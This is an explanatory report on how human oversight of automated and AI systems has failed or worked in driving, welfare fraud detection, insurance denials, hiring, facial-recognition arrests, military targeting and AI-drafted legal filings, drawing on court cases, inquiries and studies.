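Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the jury's figures, that limit would be about $128 million.

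### Is partial automation harder to supervise?

Partial automation is probably harder to supervise than full automation that operates within set limits, because the driver must notice a failure without being alerted and respond within seconds. A remote worker who supports a fully automated car receives a specific question, and the car can usually wait or pull over. The Tempe crash supports this explanation, since Uber was developing a fully driverless car but had given its test driver the same job of constant watching.

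That does not establish that driverless cars are safer than assisted ones. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, while both BlueCruise crashes happened on highways. Crash investigations also provide little evidence of how often alert drivers correct an assistance system's mistakes. A fair test would compare crash rates for the two designs on similar roads, but regulators don't collect the mileage data needed for that comparison.

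One reply is that driverless services also depend on human supervision during testing. Waymo spent years testing its cars with people behind the wheel before it removed them, and it opens its service one area at a time. Constant supervision can therefore work well enough to develop a safer system, at least when a company selects, trains and monitors the drivers. Car owners get little of that preparation, and many use driver assistance because they want to pay less attention.

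Restricting where a system operates is not enough by itself. Hands-free BlueCruise worked only on approved, mapped highways, but still relied on the driver to notice a stopped car. Waymo's limits work better because the car must handle whatever it meets inside them or stop safely. The construction-zone incidents suggest Waymo had extended those limits to freeways too soon. Waymo will continue testing with trained specialists during the pause, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

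## What happens when AI helps decide on benefits, insurance and jobs?

A wrong decision about a benefit, a treatment or a job is harder to notice than a driverless car entering a work zone, which workers and police can see. The decision usually reaches one person in a letter or an email, and that person often can't tell whether software or an official made the mistake. Several governments ran faulty systems for years before anyone stopped them. Most of those systems used fixed rules or early machine learning, but their human checks failed in ways that a better model would not necessarily fix.

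### Robodebt: removing the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and sent debt notices where the two didn't match. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered much longer periods. The system estimated fortnightly income by "income averaging", which assumes that a person's earnings are spread evenly over the year. An expert who advised the royal commission on the scheme explained in Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that this assumption rarely holds for students or people without standard full-time hours.

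Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops work and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The system averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treats that amount as unreported income for the months she was claiming and calculates that she owes money.

Until Robodebt, officials normally investigated such a mismatch before raising a debt, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The scheme dropped most of that work and left recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. Checking each one for half an hour would have required nearly 270 full-time staff.

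Australia's robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Recipients could appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even as numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. Each ruling settled only the debt of the person who appealed.

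A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarised the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped only if they could check the averaged figure. An official instructed to accept it would have raised the same debts, which is roughly what happened in Michigan.

### Michigan: staff who inherited the error

Michigan's MIDAS system, described earlier, also relied on averaging. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the agency spread them across every week of the quarter to check whether someone had earned money while claiming unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system decided many fraud cases automatically and passed others to investigators.

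The earlier 93% error rate came from the state's first review, which covered only some of the computer's decisions. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

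The reasons so many of the investigators' findings failed are more informative than the gap between the two rates. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that, partway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff. Of those, 72% rested on averaged wages, which meant investigators had started with wrong information about when people had worked. Another 15% were reversed after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

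A reversal didn't always clear the person completely. Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. The agency also dropped cases built on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few of those people may have committed fraud. The distinction between a mistake and fraud still mattered a great deal to the accused, because only fraud carried the penalties.

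Even people who saw the system's questions might not learn why it suspected them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state auditor found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 but was still collecting money on old ones in January 2017, when a federal judge ordered it to stop collecting until staff had reviewed each case.

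### The Dutch affair: a score without reasons

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. When the model gave a family a high score, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

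An official in that position has no particular fact to check. She can search the whole file for problems, but after seeing a high score, she may take an ordinary missing receipt as confirmation. The law students who reviewed debt cases did well partly because their tool pointed to the passage behind each recommendation.

Parents knew just as little. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority asked them for more evidence but refused to say what was missing or incorrect. Tens of thousands of people faced false accusations of fraud before the affair became public in 2018.

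The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The Dutch privacy regulator found that the tax authority had acted illegally and discriminated by treating dual nationality as a possible risk, and fined it €2.75 million. The regulator also fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

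Giving officials the reasons for each score might not have been enough. BTW Media reports that a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state. Politicians had pressed for tougher enforcement, the law left officials little room for leniency, and the courts upheld harsh results. A parent with a sympathetic case could therefore still lose an appeal.

### A benefit system in current use

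Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An official makes the final decision. The department's internal fairness analysis of February 2024, which the Guardian reported that December, found that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race or sex.

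The official's role, which gave the department some reassurance, addresses only part of the problem. Even if she cleared every innocent claimant, some groups would still face more investigations and longer waits for urgent money than others. She also can't correct the model's selection of cases, because she sees only the people it flagged.

### Doctors who sign denials

Health insurers often have a doctor approve each refusal. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared each treatment with a list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and doctors could approve the resulting refusals in batches. At that speed, one doctor could refuse 24,000 claims in eight hours, while the reviewer in the insurance example could check 96 a day.

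Journalists who saw company documents reported the review time, and no court has confirmed it. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it applied to bills for care patients had already received. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the system to go ahead.

Families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used estimates from its nH Predict tool to end payment for care that patients still needed, against doctors' advice, and that the tool was wrong 90% of the time. The tool estimates how long someone will have to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The judge did not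 decide whether the tool was inaccurate.

### Medicare's trial

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must get approval before providing certain treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests with AI. They can approve a treatment without a person's agreement, but a clinician must review and agree to every denial. This selective review is sensibly biased towards approving treatment.

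The companies' incentives work against that safeguard. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but lose that share for any denial a patient overturns on appeal. Poor quality scores reduce their pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued to obtain. Requiring a clinician to review every denial also doesn't guarantee a careful review, since Cigna's doctors signed their denials too.

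In Texas, the reviewing company approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after review by a physician, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later, which suggests the physicians were doing more than confirming refusals. Some of the change may have come from doctors sending better paperwork, and the figures don't show whether the remaining 16% deserved refusal.

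Elsewhere, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them refused more than it approved, and Medicare officials questioned its pattern of denials. Delay was also a serious problem. In February, New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. The companies that replied mostly blamed technical trouble and a rushed start. Ohio's contractor planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so no patient would be wrongly refused, but no request would be reviewed during that time.

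In the first study of the trial, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Services that officials had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall. The effect weakened in the second quarter. The study could not determine whether the care patients went without was necessary or wasteful. Because the trial is meant to cut waste, it succeeds only if most of that care was wasteful.

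The WISeR trial is due to run until the end of 2031. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off the trial's funding, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December.

### What appeals leave out

The 90% error rate alleged against UnitedHealth's tool comes from denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are correct and the 0.2% also applies to denials, patients would have appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials, and 18 of those would have been errors. The other 9,980 would be untested, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

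In general,

e = a·r + (1 − a)·u

where e is the error rate among all refusals, a is the share that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the error rate among refusals that nobody appeals. An organisation knows a and r from its own records, but it has to investigate to learn u.

The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* cites an analysis of limited insurance data in which patients appealed 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals. The table applies those rates to different values of u and assumes that each successful appeal corrected an error.

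| Errors among refusals nobody appealed | Errors among all refusals | Share of errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| 20% | 23.3% | 20% |
| 67% | 67% | 7% |

The appeal statistics are the same in all four rows. An insurer might favour the top row, arguing that people with good cases are the ones who appeal, while its critics might favour the bottom row.

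Michigan is a rare case where the agency later reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The agency examined the other 62,784 and reversed about 70% of them, or roughly 44,000. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

People have many reasons not to appeal a bad decision. They may be ill, they may never see the notice, or, like the Dutch parents, they may be unable to find out what they have to disprove. Low appeal rates also weaken the penalty in Medicare's trial. If patients there appealed 7% of wrong denials and always won, a company would still keep its payment for 93 of every 100. (Doctors can also resubmit a request, which would lower that number.)

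An agency can estimate u by re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 should give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true value. In the US food-benefit programme, states check payments in a similar way by re-examining a random sample of households' cases every month, and federal reviewers check part of the states' work. For the 2024 financial year, these reviews put overpayments and underpayments together at 10.9% of benefits, which could not have been calculated from complaints.

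### Rejection before a person looks

Job applicants can seldom appeal, and may not know that software assessed them. Some employers set fixed requirements, such as a licence, and the system rejects anyone who doesn't meet them. Other tools rank or label candidates. A feature in Workday's software, which many large employers use to handle applications, extracts the skills from a job advertisement and an applicant's CV, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

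A label can have the same effect as a rejection even if the software rejects nobody. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter has two hours to read CVs. At three minutes each, she has time for only the 40 that the software ranked highest. She may judge those carefully, but no person has considered the other 460. In the hiring experiments described earlier, participants at least saw the candidates whom the AI had marked down.

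Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. In July 2024 the court let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

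In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend candidates, because its software can't reject anyone unless the employer is involved. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court rejected this argument because software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. The court considered only whether the allegations were substantial enough to justify notifying other applicants, and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

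More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

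Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. It is reasonable to doubt, then, that a rejection alone shows the software was at fault. But the similar outcomes are weak evidence that the software is fair, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, with and without the feature. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert could not have run that test.

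### The case for automation

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that critics compare them with an ideal official. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had returned fraud decisions to trained staff, judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard on appeal. That figure has the limits described above, but it hardly suggests that the staff were reliable.

Human hiring is biased too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fake applications to large American employers, and found in a 2022 paper that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. The European professionals who overrode a fair model to favour their own nationality were also biased. Automation can also be faster. The company running Medicare's trial in Texas says that most of the requests it approves get an answer the same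 day.

Software applies the same rule to everyone, so an auditor can test it on thousands of cases and a developer can correct it once, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of officials. But this only helps if someone runs the test and acts on the result. Robodebt applied its rule consistently, and so repeated the same error for more than four years.

### A review that worked

The best evidence that people can correct an automated decision system comes from Michigan. In a second review, staff re-examined the findings one by one, including those that nobody had appealed, and reversed about 44,000. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

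The investigators who worked alongside MIDAS had also looked at individual cases, but the later reviewers could reject the averaged wages instead of reasoning from them, because the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging. The later reviewers also tried to contact claimants and considered documents that had arrived after the original decision. An insurer or employer could give its reviewers the same powers before a decision takes effect. In Michigan, reviewers got these powers so late that some people accused in 2013 waited more than three years for the agency to withdraw the charge.

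## How much human judgement remains in policing and military targeting?

Michigan could at least refund the money it had wrongly taken, but six months in jail or a mistaken air strike cannot be undone. Police forces and armies therefore usually promise that a person, not software, decides whom to arrest or attack. That promise offers little protection if the person has no evidence beyond what the software supplied.

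### How a face search produces a suspect

Police give face recognition software a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face into numbers, compares them with those for stored photographs and lists the closest matches, each with a similarity score. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man suing over his arrest, explains that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The list can contain hundreds of faces, and if the culprit isn't in the database, all of them are wrong.

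After a facial recognition search, an examiner or detective chooses a candidate from the results. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in 2020 covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, 2026). The examiner chose the ninth candidate, Williams, who was innocent.

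A large database makes such mistakes more convincing. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the culprit to fool a stranger. A database of 24,000 people will probably contain no such lookalike, but one of 49 million will contain about 49, and the software is designed to put them near the top of the list.

People are poor at rejecting false matches from facial recognition searches. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people recruited online saw a robber's face and three presumably innocent lookalikes. About three quarters identified one of the lookalikes as the robber. Randomly assigned similarity scores changed how alike the faces seemed but not whom people chose. In a second task, however, people most often picked whichever man had supposedly committed similar crimes before. Professional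 examiners have more practice but still err about 30% of the time in simulated searches.

### When a witness repeats the error

Detectives often test a candidate found by facial recognition software by putting his photograph in a lineup with five others and showing it to a witness. If the witness picks him, that isn't independent evidence, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit and the witness is also looking for a resemblance.

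Argueta and colleagues measured the effect with 104 students, who first studied several photographs of a "culprit" and then looked for him in a lineup. In most lineups, the researchers had replaced him with the closest match from a database of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photographs. The other five pictures stayed the same. Students picked the lookalike 8.2% of the time with the smallest database, 8.7% with the middle one and 20.2% with the largest.

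When the real culprit was present, students picked him about 55% of the time. Dividing that figure by the rate for an innocent lookalike gives the factor by which a witness's choice should multiply the odds of guilt:

55% / 8.2% ≈ 6.7 (500 photographs)

55% / 20.2% ≈ 2.7 (24,000 photographs)

If other evidence gives a suspect a 10% chance of being the culprit, a witness picking them out should raise that to about 43% in the first case and 23% in the second. These figures are rough because the experiment used only eight culprits, all of them Black men, and because some students saw the lineups with the real culprit while others saw those from the largest database. Police databases can be thousands of times larger than that one, which would probably make a witness's choice even weaker evidence.

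### What investigators did not check

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. In more than half of the cases, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky in 2024, is not among those the ACLU has named, so the total is at least 16. The true number may be much higher, because police seldom reveal that they used the software. Nobody knows how many correct arrests it has led to, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

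Yu and Wessler point out in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that ordinary police work could have cleared many of the people wrongfully arrested.

| Person arrested | Police force that sought the arrest | What a check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | He had tattoos covering his arms |
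| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Maryland forces | She was in Oklahoma at the time of the frauds |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York | He was eight inches taller than the suspect and 70 pounds heavier |

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail. So did Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman wanted by police in North Dakota, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

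In St. Louis, police investigating an assault showed a lineup to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first pointed to another man. After a detective encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, he chose Christopher Gatlin, whom the software had flagged as a possible match. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the case.

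### Matches as leads

Many police forces already forbid officers to rely on a facial recognition match alone. Orlando's policy is to treat a match as an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest, according to Right on Crime, a criminal-justice campaign group. But officers there put a decades-old photograph of Beau Burgess in a lineup, a hotel employee picked him, and police wrongly arrested him.

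*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) drew on usable records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own rules. One officer described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". The figure of 15 counts departments that did this at least once, not the share of arrests, and departments that keep good records may not be typical. The Washington Post also found that police in Austin and San Francisco got around outright bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches.

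Under a rule that a match is "only a lead", the officer still decides what counts as following it up. According to the ACLU's complaint, the policy in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, included no steps for corroborating a match before seeking a warrant. Robert Dillon, the plaintiff, lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city. His lawyers allege that the detective left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application, including licence-plate records suggesting that his vehicles were elsewhere.

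Detroit and Indiana have adopted more specific rules. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) goes further and bars police from holding a lineup after a match unless they have other evidence against the suspect. This protects the witness's memory as well as the suspect, because the mistake is hard to undo once a witness has settled on a lookalike.

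Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, one of which produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a false match, but the figures don't show whether officers now check matches better. The decline also began before the settlement.

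Courts may add to the pressure on police to corroborate AI matches before making arrests. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky, proceed, and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio says the department's policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads.

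Police say face recognition software helped identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, but federal investigators also collected phone locations and social media posts. More than 1,200 convictions followed. In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, one face recognition system outperformed eyewitnesses on poor-quality video. A person who checks the software's match by comparing faces may therefore be less accurate than the software. A better check uses a different kind of evidence, such as where the suspect's phone was.

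### Where a person can stop a strike

A planned air strike usually involves decisions by several people. Analysts nominate a target, others check the intelligence and estimate how many civilians might die, and a commander approves the attack. The crew may be able to call it off before releasing the weapon. AI can assist at any of these stages. When software only suggests targets, a person still decides whether to attack, at least formally. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

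The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. With some weapons, people may exercise that judgement when they decide where, when and against what to activate them. The directive also requires testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But it covers only weapons, so software that recommends whom to attack can fall outside it.

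### The Patriot shootings

A human operator may do little to prevent an automated weapon from hitting the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, the battery lacked a link to the wider air-defence network, and its crew had about a minute to decide. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but little information that could have shown them the classification was wrong.

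In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement. It also found that Patriot had succeeded in at least eight of nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles, its intended targets. A rule that slowed every launch might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let some of those missiles through.

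### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site *Local Call* published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked about 37,000. By their account, the army checked a sample, found that the system was right about 90% of the time and then approved broad use of its lists. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

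If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch the women among them and almost nobody else. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The disagreement is partly about what to call the software, but more importantly about how long analysts spent on each name and what they looked at. The second question could be resolved from logs, but not from anonymous recollections and an official denial.

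### Testing for meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments say people must keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase has no single definition, but most proposals require a person to have enough information about the target and the system, time to think, authority to refuse, and responsibility for the result. The table applies these conditions to the three cases.

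| Case | Information | Time | Authority to refuse | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests | Often available, but police did not seek it | Usually days or months | Yes | Mostly through lawsuits, often years later |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A false classification and no identification signal | About a minute | Yes | Inquiries blamed several failures, not one person |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Little beyond the system's output | As little as 20 seconds | Formally yes | Unclear |
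| Lavender, as the army described it | An independent review of intelligence | Not disclosed | Yes | Analysts and commanders |

The arrests are the most revealing case because the police had the time and authority that the Patriot crew lacked. Police arrested Gatlin eight months after the assault. More time would not have helped unless detectives had also looked for evidence that could prove the software wrong.

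### Is there time to decide?

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that requiring a person to approve each target can make a defence useless. A missile may arrive within seconds, and a swarm of drones may contain more targets than a crew can assess. They also argue that an army that waits for human approval could lose to an opponent that doesn't.

One reply is that people can make the important decisions beforehand, by limiting a weapon to a certain place, period and type of target. This works fairly well for a warship's guns firing at incoming missiles on the open sea, but less well where friendly aircraft share the sky, as they did when Patriot batteries shot some of them down.

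The need for speed is a much weaker argument for automation when the system is producing a list of people to attack. The officers in the Lavender accounts said that the army often struck men in their homes, where few posed an immediate threat. The officers had to work quickly because of the number of targets commanders wanted.

More staff can also allow more time for each decision. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in Iraq. If 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. Allowing ten minutes each would take about 167 people, still far fewer than 2,000. Extra staff would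 not help stop a missile already in flight, and some targets would move away during the delay, but for planned strikes the lack of time is partly the result of staffing choices.

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools were helping his forces sift data in the war with Iran, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That assurance doesn't cover how much time or information those people have.

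### Who sets the limits?

AI companies have tried to set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier dictating military policy. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

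OpenAI reached an agreement with the department instead. The terms OpenAI published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgement but not approval of each attack, so that protection depends heavily on how the department interprets its own rule.

The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and Secretary-General António Guterres had urged countries to agree a binding treaty by 2026. A separate group of government experts in Geneva was due to report to a treaty review conference in 2026 on what an agreement might contain. Many of its members want international law to require human control, while the United States has preferred the term "human judgement". The group works by consensus, so a single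 government can block a text.

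## What happens when professionals sign for work that AI wrote?

Because a lawyer signs a court filing, responsibility for it is much clearer than for a mistaken air strike, where it may be spread over analysts, commanders and a crew. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. Lawyers have still signed hundreds of filings containing cases or quotations that an AI made up.

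### How an invented case reaches a court

A language model produces likely text. Legal citations follow a regular pattern of party names, volume, page and year, so the model can compose a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. A lawyer who asks for support for an argument may get such a citation, with a summary that supports it. If she copies both into her brief without looking up the case, a colleague may catch the error when checking citations. Otherwise, only the opposing lawyers and the court can catch it.

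Specialist products reduce this risk by searching a legal database before they answer, but they don't remove it. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better.

Some filings cite invented cases, some attribute made-up quotations to real cases, and others cite a real case for something it never decided. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

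Such errors can also get into decisions. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of these cases includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Have sanctions slowed the growth?

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), lists 100 suspected or confirmed cases in Britain.

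Courts' responses vary widely. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest, $110,204, came in an Oregon case. Some judges only issue a warning, as Choe-Groves (2026) did in Delaware in August. A New York judge went further, ending a case by ruling against the offending lawyer's side and ordering him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

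The number of cases has kept rising. The first row below comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the last column is calculated from the totals.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | About 712 | |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

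About 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025, an average of fewer than two a day. The pace in 2026 has been nearly three times as fast, though it did not increase between spring and autumn. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Sanctions have not reversed the trend, but they may have slowed it. Far more lawyers now use AI, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material could be falling while the total rises, but nobody counts how many filings are AI-assisted. Charlotin's count also grows as he finds older decisions, and judges may have become better at spotting invented material. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that uneven penalties have failed to deter lawyers and that Congress should make federal courts report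 them. Better records would at least make the effect of penalties easier to study.

### The head of the AI committee

The Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger had a review policy but still filed a brief with false quotations in January 2026, in a dispute over legal fees in the state's Court of Chancery. The opposing lawyers spotted the errors within five days.

Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to check AI output for accuracy and completeness, and that more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He had used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, then left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The citation check missed the errors, and Rollo filed the brief without reading the cited cases or rechecking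 the citations himself. The policy therefore failed at the step it relied on most, review by an experienced lawyer.

His correction was also inadequate because, although it removed the quotation marks from the false quotations, it kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, the brief still cited a decision about spending company money on oneself to support a general statement about company managers' financial interests.

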